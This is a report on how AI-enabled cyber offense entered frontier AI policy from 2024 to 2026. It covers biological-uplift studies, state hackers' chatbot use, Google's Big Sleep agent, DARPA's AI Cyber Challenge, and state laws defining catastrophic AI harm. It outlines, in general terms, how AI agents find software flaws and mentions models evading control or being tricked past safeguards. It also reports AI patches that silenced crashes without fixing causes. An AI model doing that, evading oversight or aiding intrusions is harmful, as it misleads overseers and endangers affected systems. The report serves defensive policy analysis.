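# How AI-enabled cyber offense rose on the frontier AI policy agenda, 2024 to 2026

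## Cyber and biological risk in AI policy at the start of 2024

AI-enabled cyber offense is the use of AI to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or to run an intrusion, without the owner's permission. At the start of 2024, governments treated it as one of several possible misuses of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. Biological misuse, the use of AI to help make or release a harmful biological agent, caused more alarm. By late 2026, governments were acting more directly on cyber offense than on any other AI misuse.

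That change is easier to follow if the reader knows what each kind of attack involves and where a language model (a system such as ChatGPT that produces text and computer code) could help an attacker.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually starts with reconnaissance, learning what software the target runs, who works there, and who might open a convincing email. The way in is often a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Many vulnerabilities are publicly known and have fixes that some owners have not installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so it has no fix, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker. Zero-days are also rarer. To use a vulnerability, the intruder needs an exploit, the code or sequence of steps that turns the flaw into access or damage. Many intruders instead trick an employee into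 giving up a password, which is the purpose of a phishing email.

Once inside one machine, the intruder moves through the network, collecting passwords and permissions and trying to avoid detection by security software, until he reaches the systems he came for. The last step is theft or damage, such as copying files, encrypting them and demanding a ransom, or shutting equipment down.

A language model can help at nearly every step of a cyberattack, and much of the help is mundane. The appendix to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) sorts this help into nine categories. Some cover preparation, such as gathering information on a target, understanding a reported flaw or writing a phishing email in a language the attacker speaks badly. Others cover the break-in and its aftermath, such as building malicious software, getting past two-factor authentication or making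 hostile activity look like normal traffic. Microsoft's analysts based the categories partly on what they had observed and partly on what they thought possible, so the list doesn't show how much a model helps with each task. The amount could vary enormously. Help with an email may save an attacker an hour, while a model that found zero-days in bulk would give him something very few people can produce.

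People who called hacking a catastrophic risk had large-scale attacks in mind, since a single break-in is seldom a catastrophe. Hospitals, banks and power companies run much of the same software, so one exploit may work against thousands of organizations at once, including those that run critical infrastructure (the systems whose failure would endanger life or the economy). Such an attack would cause wide disruption, such as power cuts, frozen payments and hospitals sending patients elsewhere. Some people would die, mostly indirectly. The supply of skilled labor limits how many such attacks anyone can run at once, and automation could loosen that limit.

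### The stages of a biological attack

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 would help someone create a biological threat. It divided the process into ideation (choosing an agent), acquisition (obtaining it), magnification (growing enough of it), formulation (putting it into a usable form) and release. Every stage requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. The researchers noted that access to information, which is what the models of 2023 offered, is not sufficient to create a biological threat.

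*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) makes the case that language models could add to biological risk because, while a search engine returns documents, a model can combine many sources, explain them to a non-expert and point out things the user did not know to ask about. One example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed. One hypothesis is that it failed partly because its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, had a basic misunderstanding that a patient tutor might have corrected. The paper left open whether the models of the day were any better than a search engine for learning such subjects.

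A single successful biological attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe, because a contagious agent multiplies without further work by the attacker. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, opened with COVID-19 as an example of how much damage even a moderate pandemic can do. Such attacks would be rare, but one might kill more people than any plausible computer attack would.

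Ranking risks by their worst case therefore puts biology first, while ranking them by what is likely to happen next year probably puts hacking first, since criminals and spies already break into networks every day. Much of the later disagreement about priorities comes from this choice of ranking, which testing AI models cannot settle.

### What governments put in writing in late 2023

On October 30, 2023, US President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register. Its central term was the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and uses across many contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. Section 3(k) gave three examples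 of such a risk:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceptive or obscure means.

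The list was open-ended because the words "such as by" introduced it. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses.

The weapons clause and the cyber clause require different kinds of evidence. The weapons clause is about what a model does for non-experts, and testing that properly means observing people work with and without the model. The cyber clause, which doesn't mention the user's skill, is about what software can do automatically, so a tester can check it by giving a model a program to attack.

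The order's reporting rules covered both biology and hacking. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of these models to share their safety-test results with the government. Until official testing guidance existed, the requirement covered the results of any tests a company had run on a few named subjects, including help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits. The provisional reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, but a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

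Elsewhere, the order gave more attention to biology than to hacking. Section 4.4 dealt with CBRN threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It called for a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and for a framework under which companies selling synthetic DNA and similar molecules would screen their orders. On hacking, American cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity, and agencies were to assess how AI might expose critical infrastructure to attack. The order also directed the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in the government's own systems, so AI was already a defensive tool in cyber policy as well as a danger. The order is no longer in force, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy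 Development and Use*, an entry in a policy-document database, lists it as defunct.

Two days after the signing, ministers and officials met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They wrote that they were "especially concerned" by the risks of frontier AI "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They did not rank the two domains. They agreed to little beyond building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, developing their own policies and meeting again in 2024.

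### Why biology led the debate

Policy documents gave hacking nearly the same weight as biological risk, but legislators paid more attention to biology, and one hearing shows why. On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he divided the risks of AI into short, medium and long term and asked the senators to focus most on the medium term, two to three years ahead. He worried about misuse in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology".

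His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. He wrote that some steps in causing biological harm depend on knowledge that nobody can find through Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two or three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. He reported much less about other fields, saying he suspected that similar misuse "may be possible in the cyber, chemical, and nuclear domains". Anthropic kept the details of the biological work for private briefings, which was prudent but left outsiders unable to check it.

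Senators took up the witnesses' warnings about biological risk. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of the public's fear of "pandemic-grade viruses" and said that several witnesses had put the gravest biological dangers about two years away. The next day, TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) described alarm in both parties, focused on a biological attack.

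In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and given advice on obtaining them and on making up for missing laboratory skills. The paper concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

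The classroom exercise could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine. That comparison is the basis of uplift, which is how much better or faster a person does a harmful task with an AI model than with the other means available. A chatbot may give alarming information but provide no uplift if the same information is easy to find online. Uplift also depends on the person. A novice and a trained biologist need different kinds of help, so a model that helps one may do little for the other.

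OpenAI tried to measure uplift directly in a study published in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release. Graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing which participants had used GPT-4.

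With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the model did not save participants time. The results are weak evidence for or against uplift, because with 25 people in each arm of each group, the test could detect only very large effects. The gap between experts and students is even harder to interpret, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may explain their larger gain as much as their training does. The researchers also found from the search histories that, even without AI, detailed information on dangerous agents was easier to find than they had expected.

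Mouton and colleagues at RAND had tried a different design. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND recruited 15 teams of three to play the attackers and plan one of four biological attacks. All the teams had internet access, and two teams per scenario also had a chatbot, each a different one. RAND concluded that the existing generation of language models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. Walsh thought this might claim too much, because the teams only wrote plans. Later trials would need to test whether a model would help someone carry out a plan in a laboratory.

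Neither study did much to lower the concern. Amodei's warning was a forecast for roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026, and he had conceded from the start that the models of 2023 were unreliable. A null result for GPT-4 was consistent with both his forecast and the view that there was little to fear. OpenAI's own researchers thought future systems might give malicious actors sizable benefits. Biology led the debate because of the severity of the worst case and an extrapolation to future models, since the available measurements were weak evidence either way. It may also have drawn more attention because a chatbot that coached amateurs in germ warfare was a new problem, while hacking was a familiar one that agencies and an industry were already working on.

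### Hacking with language models, as of February 2024

The evidence on hacking, by contrast, came from records of what real attackers had typed. On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, close business partners, published companion reports on five groups linked to governments. Microsoft's analysts tracked the groups' activity and shared their findings with OpenAI, which closed the accounts it had identified. OpenAI's report was titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

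| Group, by Microsoft's name | State link | Main uses of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research on satellite communications and radar; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting likely phishing text; questions about publicly known flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (assessed link to the Revolutionary Guard) | Phishing emails; code snippets; attempts to write code that evades detection |
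| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; debugging; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies and public figures; translating technical papers; fixing code |

Most of these uses were things an office worker or a junior programmer does with a chatbot. Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary search engine use, and reported that the model had refused when the group asked for help with apparently malicious code. The general finding was that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool". Microsoft had identified no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely, and neither company had yet seen a particularly novel technique.

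OpenAI stated its conclusion in terms of uplift. Earlier tests with outside security experts had found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what public non-AI tools could already do. By that measure, hacking and biology looked similar in early 2024, since the model helped a little in each and no large gain had been demonstrated.

The reports could not give a complete count of threat actors using AI. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, about 160 of them tied to states, and presented the five as a sample. The companies could see only activity on services they monitored, so they would have had no such record of a group running a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Other bodies were studying the problem too, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published its own assessments.

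Still, the activity in these logs fell well short of the automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation described in the cyber clause of Biden's order. The closest example in either company's account was Emerald Sleet asking a chatbot to explain Follina, a vulnerability in a Microsoft diagnostic tool. The vulnerability had been public since 2022.

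## AI systems begin to find real software flaws, 2024 to August 2025

Finding an unknown software flaw is much harder for an AI system than explaining a public one. Over the next eighteen months, teams at Google and in a contest run by the US military's research agency used AI systems to find unknown flaws, first one at a time and then dozens. The teams were defenders and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. An attacker would search for flaws in much the same way, so the results also matter for cyber offense.

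### Fuzzing and its limits

For years, fuzzing has been the main automatic way to find software flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Many crashes happen because the program has read or written memory it should not touch, and an attacker who can control that mistake may be able to take over the machine. Modern fuzzers also track which lines of code each input reaches and keep altering the inputs that reach new lines.

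A fuzzer does not need to analyze how the program works, so it can run cheaply for months. But random changes rarely produce a valid document or database query, so the program rejects most inputs early. Someone also has to write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes inputs to one part of the program, and the fuzzer does not test parts that no target reaches.

Language models first helped by writing these targets. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes a method in which a model reads a function's source code and drafts a target for it. If the draft does not compile, the model revises it using the error messages. After a short trial run and a longer one, the model classifies each crash as a flaw in the program or a mistake in the target. Google used this method on open-source software and increased coverage in 272 projects. The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities that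 earlier fuzzing had missed. One was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet depends on, and had probably been there for two decades.

That result was useful, although ordinary fuzzing still found the flaws after the model had extended the code it could reach. Google had by then reported over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years of fuzzing, so 26 more added little to the total. The age of the OpenSSL flaw was more striking, because years of testing had missed it.

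### How a language model searches for a flaw

A model can also search for flaws by reading code, much as a human researcher does. In June 2024, Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, introduced a system for this called Naptime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* says the name came from the team's hope that they could nap while it did their jobs. Project Zero and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, developed Naptime into Big Sleep, an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a command line). Big Sleep could browse source code and run a program in a debugger, which shows what the program does as it runs.

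In October 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) published extracts from the agent's log, which show the stages of the search:

1. **Reading.** The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code, with the programmer's note on it, and asked for related problems that might remain. Programmers often fix one mistake and leave a similar one nearby, and attackers look for these leftovers too.
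2. **Hypothesis.** The agent judged that SQLite might mishandle certain conditions in a database query, and picked out functions to examine.
3. **Test.** It adapted a test that came with the change. The test failed because it needed a missing extension, so the agent searched the code for a built-in feature that would serve instead and wrote a new query.
4. **Crash.** The query made the program stop. SQLite used the number −1 as a special marker for one column, while another function expected only ordinary column numbers. In a normal build, the program would have written outside the memory set aside for it.
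5. **Report.** The agent explained the cause and gave a one-line query that reproduced the crash.

SQLite's developers wrote the patch themselves on the day they received the report. No official release had contained the flaw, so users were never exposed.

The agent's hypothesis was vague, and the bug it found was slightly different from the one it was looking for. Its explanation was much better once it had a crash to explain. Because language models can describe flaws that do not exist, their reports are worth a maintainer's time only if they come with a test that anyone can repeat.

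The researchers then tried to find the same bug by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time, even though they had checked that the fuzzer's starting examples contained the relevant keywords. The comparison somewhat favored the agent, because the fuzzer works poorly on text formats such as database queries. Google Project Zero called the results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective. The team nonetheless believed that this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The agent had triggered a crash but had not produced an exploit.

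### The flaw that Google said attackers were about to use

On July 15, 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, reported in *A summer of security* (2025) that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-6965. He described the flaw as "known only to threat actors" and at risk of exploitation. He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent "to directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

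A Google spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the company's threat-intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. The spokesperson said the group passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google would not name the attackers or describe the clues.

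Google also refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details, according to *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders could confirm that the flaw existed and that SQLite had fixed it in late June, but not that an attack was imminent or how far the clues had narrowed the search before the agent began. SecurityWeek found no reports of attackers exploiting SQLite flaws of this kind, and no such flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, though that catalogue is known to be incomplete. Google had a plausible reason for secrecy, since details could reveal to the attackers how it had spotted them, but the claim still rests on Google's word, and the company was promoting its own product.

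If the account is right, the attackers found the flaw first. Big Sleep then helped defenders find it, starting from evidence human analysts had collected.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Better public evidence came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's health counterpart, ARPA-H, joined in March 2024. Teams had to build systems that found and patched flaws without human help.

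DARPA had held a similar contest in 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, the 2016 systems detected, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs. The new contest used real open-source software and did not require working exploits. To show that a flaw was real, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, such as one that crashed the program. Such an input earned up to two points, and a patch earned up to six. Late submissions earned less, and a high share of wrong submissions reduced the score.

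For the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on challenges based on five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and SQLite. The organizers had planted flaws in each. The systems also found one real bug in SQLite, which prompted the Big Sleep team to look there for a more serious one. Seven teams went on to the final and received $2 million each.

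For *SoK*, the most detailed study of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had the organizers' database and the source code of all seven systems. Several of the researchers belonged to competing teams or to the organizing company, so they knew the contest from the inside but were hardly neutral. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In some challenges a system searched a whole project, and in others only a recent change to it. The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

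| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Many accounts of the final give lower rates. At the award ceremony on August 8, 2025, the contest's program manager, Carney, announced 70 planted flaws. His slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave the shares found and patched as 77% (54 of 70) and 61% (43 of 70). The organizers later established that they had planted 63. An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the rates to 86% (54 of 63) and 68% (43 of 63). The corrected article still mistakenly gives 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified",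 which is 80% (43 of 54).

The rise from 37% to 86% does not measure how much AI models improved, because the teams also had another year to build their systems, the projects and planted flaws were different, and the rules had changed. In the semifinal, a system had to trigger a flaw itself before it could earn points for patching it. The final dropped that requirement.

The 18 real flaws are a better sign of practical value, since nobody had planted them. Six were in C programs and 12 were in Java programs. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The systems produced patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues report higher totals, with 25 real flaws found and 12 patched.

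### What the language models added

The contest systems combined language models with fuzzers and other older tools, so their scores alone do not show what the models contributed. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a fuzzer without a language model on the planted flaws, under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because Java programs often expect highly structured inputs.

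The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Reaching some of them required input in a complicated format, or text that the program first decoded or decompressed. A model can work out the required input by reading the code, whereas a fuzzer has to find it by trial and error. Models seem to have helped most when something narrowed the search. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges where the system knew which lines of code had recently changed, and Big Sleep had also started from recent changes.

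The models also had limits. Every system missed two flaws that required several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, where small errors in reasoning add up. Much of the final ranking depended on whether systems kept running. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 393 points to 219 for the runner-up, the security firm Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to systems that broke down. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space when compiled, which probably crashed two of the leading competitors. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, also credited the older tools. Giving them up "is not the way to go", he said in The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025).

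DARPA's best-known figure, about $152 a task, is the cost per successful submission. On Carney's slides, a submission could be an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking such items. One flaw could yield several successful submissions, and several teams could each score on it, so the figure understates the cost of finding and fixing a flaw, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported it as that cost. The seven teams together spent $359,000, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, or $8,300 for each one patched. A single system might cost less, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work. Even the higher figures are small compared with the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which DARPA put at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

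The contest was designed to encourage patching, but patches were the weaker part of the results. Zhang and colleagues asked two AI coding tools to fix the planted flaws and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. Between 38% and 46% of those patches were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by capping the number of times a faulty loop could run. Others changed what the program did. Two of the strongest contest systems did better, but about 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. It is harder to check automatically that a patch works and breaks nothing else than to detect a crash.

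### How officials received the results

Officials presented the technology mainly as a gain for defenders, who had long lacked skilled people. Before the final, DARPA's acting director, Rob McHenry, told a security conference that language models combined with formal methods (mathematical proofs that code behaves as intended) could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities", CyberScoop reported. His successor, Stephen Winchell, said the contest's tools would give defenders "a much-needed edge". In *AIxCC* (2025), a DARPA podcast recorded after the final, office director Kathleen Fisher said the contest had "changed the future of cybersecurity".

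The health officials were concerned about ransomware, software that encrypts an organization's files until it pays, which had repeatedly forced hospitals to turn patients away. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* records that the agency committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the tools into use. Jennifer Roberts, one of its office directors, hoped that ransomware attacks across hospitals would "become a thing of the past". Better patches alone could not achieve that, because they don't prevent attacks that use stolen passwords. Roberts was more cautious at the final, telling reporters that "maybe we can actually secure networks" and repeating the "maybe", according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*.

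In the same article, Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of health, said that patching a vulnerability in health care can take an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries. An AI system that writes a patch in 45 minutes shortens only the first part of that wait. Hospitals run old, specialized devices around the clock and cannot easily stop to update them. Until they install the patch, an attacker who learns of the flaw can still use it.

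Congress was interested in AI hacking for attack as well as defense. On March 25, 2025, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee held a public hearing on military cyber tools in general, after a closed session with DARPA and other defense bodies. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025) records the chairman, Mike Rounds, asking how AI could help the Pentagon field "exquisite, offensive, and defensive cyber tools". He counted American innovators and technology companies among the country's advantages in cyber conflict, but warned that the gap was closing and that the United States could fall behind China.

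Jim Mitre of RAND gave the plainest warning at that hearing. He was speaking about artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI with human-level ability across many kinds of mental work. He said such a system might be so good at finding and exploiting flaws that a country could disable an enemy's power to retaliate with "a splendid first cyber strike". He said it might also act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches non-experts to build damaging software, which resembles the worry about novices and biological weapons that senators had heard in 2023. Both warnings were about future systems rather than those of 2025, and the contest could not have tested them.

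Zhang and colleagues, the researchers closest to the contest, warned of a more immediate danger, that others could adapt the systems to generate exploits or use the real flaws before fixes reached users. DARPA had required every finalist to publish its system as open-source software so that hospitals and volunteer programmers could use it for free, but attackers could download it too. The researchers left details of the real flaws out of their paper, and still judged that the release favored defenders because the systems repair flaws as well as find them. Their judgment holds where owners install fixes quickly, but O'Neill's figure suggests that many hospitals do not.

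Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Air & Space Forces Magazine in August 2025 that his firm's research for the UK's AI Security Institute had found language models good at writing patches but much less skilled at writing exploits. He called exploits "a much more niche problem and much more complicated". On that evidence, AI had achieved automated discovery, the first capability in the cyber clause of Biden's 2023 order, but was well short of the second, automated exploitation.

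That gap reflected the models of the time, and later ones could close it. Tech Policy Press reported that by June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview arrived, a House subcommittee was hearing about models that could find and exploit unknown flaws on their own. Google had also become less confident about the near future. In written testimony to Congress that month, it still expected AI to help defenders harden their software, but warned that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term" (Google, 2026).

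## How US state laws came to define a catastrophic AI cyberattack, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Hacking was already a crime, so the laws regulate the companies that develop the models. Each law has to define the harm that a developer must assess and report, including how much damage an AI cyberattack must cause and whether an attack directed by a person counts.

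California's first bill, SB 1047, covered cyberattacks that people carried out with a model's help. The laws now enacted in all three states cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. They cover expert-level AI help to a person making a biological weapon, but not to a person breaking into a computer network.

### What each text covers

State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047 in February 2024. His office cited risks to critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and new biological weapons as reasons for the bill, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this included mass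 casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave "precise instructions" for. A separate clause covered crimes that a model committed with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", whatever the target. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

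- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's SB 53 was final. The act covers serious crimes in general, provided that the model "acts with no meaningful human intervention", and does not contain the word "cyberattack". Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and the bill that did so (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced its definition with California's. Illinois used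 the same wording in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Must the target be critical infrastructure? | Does it count if a person directs the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Yes, under the cyber clause | Yes, if the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
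| SB 53, draft of July 8, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No | Yes |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | No, if the direction is meaningful |
| RAISE Act as passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Probably not |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | No, if the direction is meaningful |
| SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | No, if the direction is meaningful |

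Either the casualties or the damage is enough to meet the definition. The enacted laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as the provisional reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order.

### How California dropped assisted attacks

SB 53 originally covered AI that helped people carry out cyberattacks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes a draft with a list of "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The list also included the capacity to commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony "with limited human intervention", a condition the draft did not apply to cyberattacks.

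The final text merged the two items, so the condition now applies to both. The condition also became stricter, changing from "limited" human intervention to "no meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision. New York's bill had already changed in a similar way, from "limited human intervention" in an early State Senate text to "no meaningful human intervention" before the legislature passed it.

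It is not clear who asked for the change in California. The same committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), dated September 11, lists ways legislators had narrowed the bill since the July vote "to address opposition concerns". One was folding "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, where the cyber wording changed. The analysis does not link that step to any organization. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) records amended versions on September 2 and 5, so the change was probably made in one of those.

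The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. Industry pressure is the most likely explanation for the narrowing as a whole, but the cyber change could also have been a side effect of merging two overlapping clauses.

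Because of the change, a model that gives criminals expert help with a billion-dollar intrusion does not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if the criminals supervise it. The legislature's findings at the top of the act are broader. They refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and list AI-enabled hacking first among their examples, ahead of biological attacks.

California's enacted wording also had advantages. Almost any capable model can "assist in a cyberattack", the phrase in the July draft. The state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI exposed in 2024, for example, had used chatbots to translate documents and fix code. The draft still required a material contribution to a very large loss, but developers would have had trouble deciding which kinds of help to test for. Under the enacted clause, they can test more narrowly for whether a model can carry out an attack by itself. Unlike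 the main cyber clause of SB 1047, the enacted clause also applies when the target is not critical infrastructure.

Like SB 53, Biden's 2023 executive order treated weapons and hacking differently, but its cyber clause was broader than SB 53's because it covered models "enabling" offensive operations, which could include operations run by people.

### A hospital attack under each text

Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to disable a network of hospitals. The group picks the target, has the model plan the intrusion and write the exploit, and approves each stage. The hospitals turn patients away, but investigators cannot trace any deaths to the attack. The attack causes $1.2 billion in damage.

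Under **SB 1047**, this attack would very likely have counted as a critical harm. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state, which would include a large hospital network. The damage is more than twice the threshold, and a working plan of attack would have counted as "precise instructions", even though criminals directed the attack. The cyber clause would not have applied if the model had only polished the ransom note.

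Under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, the damage is above the threshold, but the cyber clause does not apply because the group's approval of each stage is human supervision. The clause on evading control also fits poorly, because the model is doing what its users want. The wording requires the model itself to do the evading, though a lawyer might argue that a model tricked into ignoring its safeguards has escaped its developer's control. The developer would probably have no duty to report the attack as a critical safety incident.

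The RAISE Act as passed is the hardest case. Its requirement of "no meaningful human intervention" seems to exclude the group's attack, but the same clause covers conduct that would amount to "aiding and abetting" a crime, which normally means helping another person commit one. The text also has a test for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor", so its drafters expected some harms to involve people, though perhaps only in the weapons cases. *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarized the bill as covering a model that could help a person commit a foreseeable crime. The narrower reading, which excludes the attack, is more natural because a model's conduct had to meet both conditions, but a court could have adopted either reading.

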